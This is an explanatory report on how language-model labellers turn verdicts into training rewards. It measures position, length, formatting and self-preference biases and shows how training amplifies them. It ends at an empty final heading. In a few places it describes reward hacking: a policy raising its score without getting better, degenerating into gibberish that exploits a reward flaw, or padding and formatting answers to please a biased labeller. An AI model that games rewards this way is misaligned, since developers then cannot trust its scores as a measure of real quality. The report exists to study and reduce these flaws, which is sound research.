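# Biases and Blind Spots of Language Models That Label Training Rewards

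## How a language model's verdicts become a training reward

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Further training shapes how it answers questions and carries out tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. In the early systems, people supplied the scores by comparing answers in pairs, while fixed checks, such as running a program against tests, scored the tasks that allowed them. Developers now leave a large part of the scoring to another language model or to a copy of the policy. Papers call this scoring model a judge, an annotator, a grader or a verifier, and this report calls all of them labellers. AI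 feedback means using a labeller's verdicts in place of human ones.

Two kinds of labeller error matter most for training. A bias is a systematic tendency to score answers higher or lower for a feature that makes them no better or worse, such as their length. A blind spot is a kind of question or answer that the labeller reliably misjudges, often because it lacks some knowledge. Such errors make a ranking of finished models slightly wrong, but they have larger effects in training, because the policy changes in response to whatever the labeller rewards.

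### From prompt to updated policy

A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a request to summarise a forum post. The policy generates several candidate answers. The labeller reads the prompt and the candidates and returns a verdict, which the training program converts into a number for each candidate. The program then adjusts the policy's weights so that the words of high-reward candidates become slightly more probable and the words of low-reward candidates slightly less. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. The labeller may write pages of reasoning before its verdict, but in the standard setup the program uses only the number to update the policy.

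Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), to update the model being trained. GRPO takes the rewards for a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a labeller gives four answers the scores 6, 6, 6 and 8, the last answer receives an adjusted reward of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each.

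A labeller that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm, because the subtraction removes the shared error. But small differences between scores can count as much as large ones. Scores of 6, 6, 6 and 6.2 produce exactly the same adjusted rewards as 6, 6, 6 and 8. If the four answers are equally good and the extra 0.2 came from a bias, the update still treats it like a two-point difference in quality.

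Training usually also includes a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which lowers the policy's reward the further it moves from the model it started from. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that without this penalty, a policy can degenerate into gibberish that happens to exploit a flaw in the reward.

### Three forms of verdict

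The oldest form is a choice between two answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical setup from Google. The labeller receives instructions, optionally a few worked examples, a text, and two candidate responses, and the prompt ends with the words "Preferred Response=". The program then reads the probabilities that the labeller assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", rather than a written answer, and rescales them to sum to one. The result is a soft label such as [0.6, 0.4], which records both the preference and how close the decision was. In a variant, the labeller first explains in writing which response is better and why, and the program adds this explanation to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

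A labeller can also give each answer a numerical score. Lee and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10, multiplied each possible rating by the probability the labeller gave it, and added up the results. If the labeller splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8, for example, the score is 7.5. They then rescaled the score to lie between −1 and 1. When each question has a known answer, the score can be a simple yes or no for whether the policy's answer matches it.

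The third form is a rubric check. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights, and the labeller judges the answer on each criterion separately. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual formula, in which each criterion's score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added to give the reward. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for advising a prompt visit to a doctor, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets every criterion except naming the cause earns 7. Judging the criteria separately makes the reward easier to inspect, though each check is still a language model's verdict and can have its own errors.

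Working systems often mix these forms. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, the labeller reads two responses, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score, and then ranks them. The training program runs this comparison for every pair of responses the policy wrote to a prompt.

### Two routes into training

Verdicts can reach the policy through a reward model, a separate network that learns from many verdicts to score new outputs with a number. The standard way to fit one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it for language models as follows, where r is the reward and A and B are two answers to the same prompt:

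P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and a larger gap makes the outcome more certain. To infer rewards from the recorded choices, the program adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities match those choices as closely as possible. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(p / (1 − p)). Only the gaps matter, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward for a given prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training aims at, as Rafailov and colleagues prove.

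The alternative is to skip the reward model and use the labeller's score directly while the policy trains. Lee and colleagues introduced this variant partly to address what they call staleness. A reward model learns from outputs of the initial policy, and as the policy changes, its outputs become less like those the reward model was trained on. Having the labeller score fresh outputs avoids that problem but requires running a large model throughout training. In their summarisation experiment, human raters preferred the directly trained policy to the starting model 74% of the time, against 68% for a policy trained through a reward model on labels from a labeller of the same size. When raters compared the two trained policies with each other, they preferred the directly trained one 60% of the time.

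Labeller errors affect the reward somewhat differently on each route. A reward model is a compressed copy of the labeller, so it can miss some of the labeller's quirks and add mistakes of its own. But it picks up consistent biases, because fitting captures regular patterns in the labels. The direct route has no reward model in between. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that when the labeller's rubric score is itself the reward, its biases enter the training signal at once.

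Two further methods do not fit neatly into this division. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A generative reward model is a language model trained specifically to judge, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA made one from the open model Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning on data that included human preferences. NVIDIA's stated reason is that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models and so lower the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at the task. Human judgement still enters this pipeline through the labeller's training data.

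### Origins and present use

At the end of 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, when the usual method needed tens of thousands of human comparisons. They wrote about ten principles, which they called the constitution. The assistant first criticised and revised its own answers using these principles and learned from the revisions. Then it wrote pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which response better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these AI choices about harmlessness with human choices about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used its scores as the reward for training the assistant. Crowdworkers found the result less harmful, at a given level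 of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human feedback alone. Bai and colleagues also warned that the method automates decisions further and may well obscure them.

That experiment mixed human and AI labels, so it didn't show how the two compare. Lee and colleagues compared them directly, using a large PaLM 2 model as the labeller and a much smaller one as the policy. Human raters preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. The figures for the policy trained on human feedback were 73% and 64%, differences small enough to be due to chance. Raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

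These results explain why the method spread, but they are weak evidence that the labels were free of bias. An overall win rate averages over many features of an answer, and human raters can share a labeller's bias towards some of them. The summarisation labeller agreed with human choices 78% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another on that data. It disagreed on the other 22%, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether those disagreements were random or systematic. Lee and colleagues warned that labeller biases could pass into the preferences and grow in the trained policy, and advised extreme caution in medicine, law and employment.

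By 2026 AI feedback had become a routine part of training at several leading developers. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For harder-to-verify tasks, it has dropped conventional reward models that output a single number. Instead, the model being trained (the policy) grades outputs against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek says this gives highly robust scores from a small set of human annotations. Because the policy and the grader are the same network, a gap in the policy's knowledge is likely to be a gap in the grader's as well.

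NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) shows that one model's training can combine many kinds of reward. Tests check the code, and fixed rules score the video tasks. For mathematics and science questions, another developer's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges whether the answer is right. Science and mathematics make up 95% of the examples in the stage that trains a specialist in reasoning, so nearly all of the reward in that stage depends on a language model's judgment. For conversation, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed one from Google's open model Gemma 4, and the reward is the mean of the scores on the separate rubrics. NVIDIA then trains the final Super model to imitate the word probabilities of these specialists. The final model can still pick up habits that a labeller rewarded in a specialist, even though no labeller takes part in this step.

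Mathematical proofs are a harder case, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by a faulty argument. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a model to write olympiad proofs. One language model judged which problems were suitably difficult, keeping 9,597 that an earlier Nemotron solved in one to three of four attempts. Another, GPT-5.5, graded the trained model's progress on the evaluation set. When language models both select the problems and measure progress, people on the project would find it hard to notice a blind spot that the models share.

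Anthropic gives less detail. Its January 2026 post *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses, that can be used to train later versions. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic says this phase of training was meant to produce behaviour in line with the constitution's values, but does not say how much of the reward came from AI verdicts.

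### Random noise and systematic error

Wang and colleagues write a labeller's score as a sum of three terms:

verdict = true reward + bias + noise

The true reward is the quality that the score should measure, and in open-ended tasks nobody can observe it directly. Noise is the error that varies by chance from one verdict to the next and averages zero. Bias is the error that depends on features of the answer, so it recurs whenever those features appear. A blind spot is a bias that is large for one kind of question and close to zero elsewhere. Treating the score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise is a simplification, since a labeller may, for instance, reward length more in weak answers than in strong ones, but it separates the errors that more data can average out from those that would remain.

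A labeller might score answers on a ten-point scale with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1 point, and also add 0.3 points for bullet points. The noise hides this bonus in a single verdict. But random error shrinks with the square root of the number of verdicts, so the average of 100 independent verdicts has noise of only 0.1 points, while the bonus is still 0.3. More labels therefore make the bias easier to pick up, both for a researcher and for a training algorithm. Reinforcement learning does this averaging because it spreads its updates over a very large number of verdicts. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) treats such training as the natural stress test for a judge of open-ended work because the optimisation can amplify even a small systematic error.

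Noise still slows learning. In paired comparisons, random mistakes also pull the win rates towards 50%, which shrinks the fitted reward gaps. A bias can reverse which answer comes out ahead, but random mistakes do not as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels.

Asking the same labeller again is also of limited use. Lee and colleagues had their labeller write several different explanations for each pair and averaged the resulting preferences, but agreement with human choices fell. The random sampling used to vary the explanations may have made each one worse. Even if it didn't, averaging would not remove a bias that all of the model's answers share.

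### What a small bias can become

The size of the final effect depends on the KL penalty. Its strength is a number written β (beta), and training seeks the policy with the highest expected reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

trained policy(answer) ∝ starting policy(answer) × exp(reward(answer) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; a constant for each prompt makes the probabilities sum to one. This constant cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). A small β makes the penalty weak and the multiplier large.

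Training can amplify a mild bias. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a labeller picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The true reward gap is zero, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives the longer answer an advantage of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.405 / 0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the trained policy writes the longer one about 98% of the time. At β = 1 the policy would match the labeller's 60%, and at β = 0.05 the multiplier would exceed 3,000.

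Collecting more labels does not correct this lean. With 100 comparisons, the observed share of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the lean might be mistaken for chance. With 10,000, the standard error is half a point, and the reward model learns the gap of 0.405 almost exactly. DPO shifts the odds by the same factor of 58 at its optimum, because its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss rewritten in terms of the policy.

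The way the program records verdicts can exaggerate a labeller's bias. If a labeller returns the soft label [0.6, 0.4] in favour of the longer answer on every pair, training on those soft labels leads to the same gap of 0.405. If the program keeps only the more probable choice, the longer answer wins every comparison and no finite gap fits the data, so a mild preference becomes absolute before policy training begins.

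If the bias simply adds to the true reward, the shorter answer still gets the higher reward when it is better by more than 0.405 on the same scale. With a quality difference of exactly 0.405, an unbiased labeller would pick the better answer 60% of the time. The bias therefore decides the outcome among answers of similar quality, which may be common once a policy is competent and most of its answers to a prompt are acceptable.

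The factor of 58 describes the end point of the optimisation, and actual runs usually stop well before it. β also has different effects in different systems. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, but its algorithm rescales the rewards within each group, so the formula above would not predict how far its policy moved.

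## Preferences for order, length and formatting

A labeller's verdict should depend on the content of an answer, but it often also depends on which answer comes first in the prompt, how long each answer is, and whether the text has headings and bullet points. Researchers have measured these three biases more closely than most others because they can change the order, length or formatting while keeping the content the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

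*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a study in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, measured preferences for order, length and formatting in the same five labellers. The test pairs were designed so that an unbiased labeller should call each one a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the labeller chose the answer with a given feature, minus the share in which it chose the other answer. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the labeller chose the answer with the feature every time.

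| Labeller | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The position score was at most 0.04 for every labeller. The runs date from April to June 2025, so newer labellers may have different preferences.

### Order

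Position bias means that the verdict changes when two answers swap places. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, give the formal condition. If P(A, B) is the probability that the labeller prefers A when A comes first and B second, an unbiased labeller satisfies

P(A, B) = 1 − P(B, A)

If a labeller picks response A over response B 70% of the time when A comes first, it should also pick A 70% of the time when B comes first. If it picks A only 50% of the time when B comes first, it is biased towards the response in the first position.

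Researchers test for order bias by running every pair in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. The net bias is how far the first slot's overall win rate is from 50%. The two can differ widely. For example, a labeller that picks the first slot in both orders on 10% of pairs, and the second slot in both orders on another 10%, has a flip rate of 20% and a net bias of zero.

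*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 labellers on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. Net position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Among the 16 labellers with flip rates (how often the verdict changes when the answers are swapped) for both test sets, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder and have objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder set. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias but also the most repeatable verdicts, so rerunning a labeller doesn't reveal the problem.

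Swapping the order of two answers flips more verdicts when the answers are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four labellers compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The summaries in each pair were nearly equal in length, and the labellers could not call a tie. Swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the labeller and the prompt layout. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertising, the average flip rate across eight labellers was 31%. For translations, *FiRE* (2026) reports a flip rate above 30%, with reasoning models generally flipping less often.

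Soumik's score of at most 0.04 is compatible with these results, because that test showed the labeller two identical answers and allowed a tie. A tie is easier to recognise between identical answers than between different answers of similar quality.

The favoured slot also depends on the prompt. Zarei and colleagues found that labellers favoured the summary next to the article in seven of eight settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 stuck to the first slot on 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries, and to the second slot on 26% when the article came after them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the second slot in 794 of the 908 comparisons where its choice depended on the order. A developer therefore needs to measure position bias with the training run's own prompt and task.

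Zarei and colleagues suggest that labellers choose by position when they can't tell which answer is better. In one setting, swapping the order of two summaries changed GPT-5-mini's verdict on which was more informative in 20% of cases. It never changed the verdict on fluency, where the model could usually call a tie. The pairs whose verdicts changed were barely more similar in wording than the others, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because similar wording is a poor guide to similar quality.

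If the training program randomises the order of the answers, position bias adds noise to the labels but doesn't train the policy towards any kind of answer, because an answer's content doesn't affect its slot. Suppose a labeller would pick the better answer 80% of the time without the bias, but chooses by slot alone on a random 30% of pairs. The better answer's win rate drops to 71%, and the fitted Bradley–Terry gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. The bias does more damage if the slot depends on the answer's source, for example if the newer model's answer always comes second.

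### Length

Length bias is harder to isolate because longer answers are often better. When Zarei and colleagues left length uncontrolled, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, and winners were 13 to 14 words longer on average. After the models rewrote their summaries to fit a fixed length budget, the slightly longer one won 57%. This 17-point difference is not all bias, since extra words can add facts.

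Padding and truncation controls separate a preference for length from a preference for better content. In the padding test, a model expands an answer without adding facts, so a labeller that prefers the expansion is responding to length or to the appearance of detail. In the truncation test, a program cuts a full answer short, so the longer version is better. A labeller that judges content should not prefer the padded answer but should still prefer the complete answer to the truncated one. A labeller that favours short answers regardless of content would fail the truncation test.

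Soumik used 50 padded pairs, averaging 64 words against 178, and 25 truncated pairs, averaging 485 words against 182. All five labellers passed the truncation test, choosing the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. On the padded pairs, Llama and the two Gemini models leaned towards the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be due to chance. The test is also flawed because in 16 pairs the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer.

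Saito and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2023, that used cruder padding. It repeated items in lists and checked whether the labeller preferred the repetitive version. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did so more than 90% of the time and GPT-4 less than 10%, which suggested that the bias was nearly solved. Saito and colleagues then compared labellers' choices between ordinary conversations with people's choices. For each labeller, they subtracted the error rate when people preferred the longer answer from the error rate when people preferred the shorter one. The difference was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 still had a substantial length bias in ordinary use.

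Recent measurements disagree about how much length bias remains. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict in all 21 labellers, and concluded that the problem had shrunk greatly. But they used natural pairs, in which length and quality vary together, and tested a single prompt with built-in reasoning switched off. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, when labellers picked a winner where people saw a tie, they chose the longer answer 69% of the time. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, rewrote pairs so that the worse answer was long and the better one short. This overturned 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's previously correct verdicts and 31% of o4-mini's. These results suggest that length matters most when the answers differ little in other ways, though it can outweigh a real difference in quality.

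Researchers have proposed two main causes of length bias. Saito and colleagues point out that, in their data, people also tended to prefer longer answers, so labellers may have learned the preference from human feedback. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that labellers reward the amount of information, which usually grows with length. When they pasted the same answer three times, its win rate fell below that of the original, while asking for detailed answers raised the win rate, so word count alone doesn't explain the bias. Soumik's padded answers did well with some labellers despite adding no new facts, which suggests that labellers can mistake elaboration for information.

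### Formatting

Formatting bias is a preference for markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text, over plain prose with the same content. Soumik tested 50 such pairs in both orders, so position could not explain the result. If there are no ties, a score of 0.76 means markdown wins 88% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, that win rate would produce a reward gap of about 2.0, roughly five times the 0.405 gap from a 60% preference for longer answers.

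The preference for markdown was strongest for technical questions. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, and Gemini Pro did so for mathematics. In creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, so part of the preference could be legitimate. To check this, two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the labellers and 53% for GPT-4o. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. The sample is small, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between them and the Gemini models.

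Formatting has less effect when one answer is plainly wrong. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave incorrect mathematical solutions a textbook layout and left the correct ones in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution 98% of the time, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B 91% of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' broader set of prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 22% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer had attractive formatting. The risk in training is therefore greatest for open-ended tasks, where a policy can learn to add formatting instead of improving content.

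Zhou and colleagues attribute such preferences to pretraining. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) suggests one way this could happen. Much of the high-quality text on the web comes from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, so filtering training data for quality also selects for markdown. That paper is about how models write, and nobody has yet shown that exposure to markdown in training also causes the bias in judging.

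### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, position bias looked like the most serious of these faults. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude labellers of that period, compared with 5.1% among its own human annotators. In the newer measurements, many labellers no longer strongly favour one position on average, but swapping the order of the responses still changes many close verdicts. Length bias now varies so much between models that a correction for one labeller could be wrong for another. Formatting bias had received little attention, but it was the largest bias in four of Soumik's five labellers.

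### Judging in both orders

The standard fix for position bias is to judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, which doubles the number of calls. The program can average the two verdicts, or keep the winner only if both agree and otherwise record a tie. Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders when they labelled data for training. This mattered most for small labellers, since their smallest model preferred the same slot in both orders on 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for their largest. *HRLAIF* (2024), another AI-feedback method, also averages scores over both orders.

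A simple model explains why this works. Following the approach in *DIAL* (2026), display order can enter a paired-comparison model as its own term, c. The log-odds that the labeller prefers A (the logarithm of its odds) are then:

- s(A) − s(B) + c when A comes first
- s(A) − s(B) − c when A comes second

Averaging the results from the two orders cancels c, the effect of position. The score s includes everything the labeller responds to in the answer itself, including its length and formatting. Those features move with the answer when it changes slots, so their effect has the same sign in both orders and remains after averaging.

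For example, if two answers are equally good, but length adds 0.405 to the log-odds of choosing the longer one and coming first adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing either, the labeller prefers the longer answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 36% when it comes second. The average is 58%, so the longer answer still has the advantage. Averaging the log-odds instead gives exactly the 60% that length alone would produce. Soumik's results fit this account, since judging in both orders changed the formatting scores by no more than 0.06.

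### Reasons, warnings and combinations

Soumik compared nine strategies: a plain prompt as the baseline, judging in both orders, asking for reasons first, scoring five criteria first, voting among three runs of one model, voting among different models, supplying a reference answer, and two combinations. For the strategies in the main results, the table shows how much agreement with the correct labels changed, in percentage points, as a range across the five labellers. LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

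| Strategy | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, tie if they disagree | 2 | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Reasons first | 1 | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0 to +13.0 |
| Five criteria first | 1 | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Reasons, criteria and both orders | 2 | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Ties explain much of the contrast between the two test sets. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but under the plain prompt four of the five labellers called only 3% or 4% ties. Turning disagreements into ties brought their labels closer to the human ones. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so each added tie counts as an error. In training, a tie is less harmful than a wrong label because it produces no preference, but it wastes a comparison that could have helped train the policy.

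The full combination gave the best MT-Bench result, 71.0% agreement for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $0.015. The gains of 7.5 points for Flash and 11.5 for Claude remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No strategy made a clear difference for Gemini Pro or GPT-4o.

The biases remained despite higher agreement. With the full combination, Claude's formatting score was 0.73, slightly above its baseline, and all five labellers preferred longer answers. Asking for reasons by itself reduced Claude's formatting score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But it also raised GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26, perhaps because a longer answer contains more points to praise.

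Telling the labeller to ignore length or formatting needs no extra call, but it did little to reduce either bias. Yin and colleagues tried this with three labellers and measured how often they picked the correct answer. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less, usually downwards. Having the labeller critique its first verdict for bias and then decide again worked better, though it takes three calls in total. With this method, Gemma's accuracy rose from 76% to 92% when the wrong answer was longer, and from 91% to 96% when it was better formatted. These questions all had a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method helps when two answers are equally good and differ only in style.

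Zarei and colleagues let labellers declare ties and had them write reflections on each answer before comparing the two. Together, these changes cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65% in all eight settings, but either one alone sometimes increased them. With both changes, the labellers named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons and called most of the rest ties. A training program would therefore need several times as many pairs to collect the same number of usable preferences.

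Another option is to make the answers more alike before the labeller reads them. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting, which a program can do easily, but then the labeller can't judge formatting where it matters to the task. Making answers the same length is harder. Zarei and colleagues used a word counter and repeated rewriting because first drafts met the target between 7% and 60% of the time, depending on the model. Rewriting can also change the content, so the labeller may judge a different answer from the one the policy first wrote.

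## Favouring related models, and passing on hidden traits

The effect of who wrote an answer is harder to isolate than the effect of its order, length or formatting. Self-preference is a labeller's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good or better answers from other models. A labeller can similarly favour models trained on its output. Two experiments from 2026 also suggest that a labeller's scores can pass on traits unrelated to the text it is scoring.

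### Justified and unjustified self-preference

A labeller that picks its own answers 70% of the time may be biased, or it may write better answers. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) warn that earlier studies often confused the two. Researchers can separate them by using questions with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programs, and each labeller saw each pair in both orders.

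The more accurate models chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. In pairs where exactly one solution was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own mathematics solution, partly because its own solution was usually the right one. When its own solution was wrong, it still preferred that solution 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer errors, but they were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. This pattern was weaker for code.

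The 86% probably overstates self-preference in the strict sense, because a model that has reached a wrong answer may favour the same wrong answer from anyone. A reader's comment on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* explains that judging an answer implicitly involves answering the question, and that two runs of one model tend to agree. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to show the labeller the same mistake in another model's words.

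Reasoning before the verdict made labellers less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and models trained to reason at length chose them least often. This fits the explanation that labellers choose these answers because they mistake them for correct ones, since reasoning gives the labeller a chance to find the error.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so some researchers take gold labels, the judgments they treat as correct, from models that wrote neither answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses this method and finds less self-preference in larger models. It also finds about as much self-preference in models with only pretraining as in models with further training, so the bias can't come only from the later stages. One weakness of this method is that the gold labels reflect the preferences of the models that supply them.

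### Equal answers from 20 models

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored them all from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline rate, measured by how often the model chose a given answer both times when other models had written both answers. The table shows five of the results.

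| Labeller | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Seven of the 20 were poor labellers in general, picking the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs with a large quality gap. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers and four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. A capable labeller can therefore lean either way, so a developer has to measure which way the model in use leans.

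A high self-preference score doesn't show that a model recognises its own writing. Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general style preferences, but it counts each pair of outside answers in both directions. A preference for headings, for example, raises one answer's count and lowers the other's, so it cancels out of the baseline. If the labeller's own answers contain more headings than most, the same preference still raises its self-preference score. The definition of equal quality also depends on the preferences of GPT-5 and Gemini. On deliberately difficult pairs, they agreed with three human experts 80% of the time on whether the two answers were equal in quality.

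### Preference leakage

A labeller can also favour a model that learned from its text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned three copies of the small model Mistral 7B, the "students", each on a different model's answers. The large models judged the students against each other on two sets of test questions.

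The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own labeller exceeds its average win rate under the two labellers, as a percentage of that average. The final score is the mean over both students. If the two students were equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each student won about 62% of comparisons under its own labeller and about 38% under the other.

The next table shows how the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell as the labeller became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers.

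| Relation between labeller and writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the labeller's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The effect didn't appear in every pair of models. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Because the score compares two labellers, it can't detect a bias that both share, so the near-zero result may only mean that GPT-4o and Llama had similar preferences.

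The labellers didn't seem to recognise their students. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify a student's answers, their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, no better than guessing. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their origin. In a follow-up test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content. The score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. The reductions were smaller for Llama and Gemini. Leakage was lowest for mathematics and higher for subjective questions, where style can affect the verdict more.

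### Attempts to remove the bias

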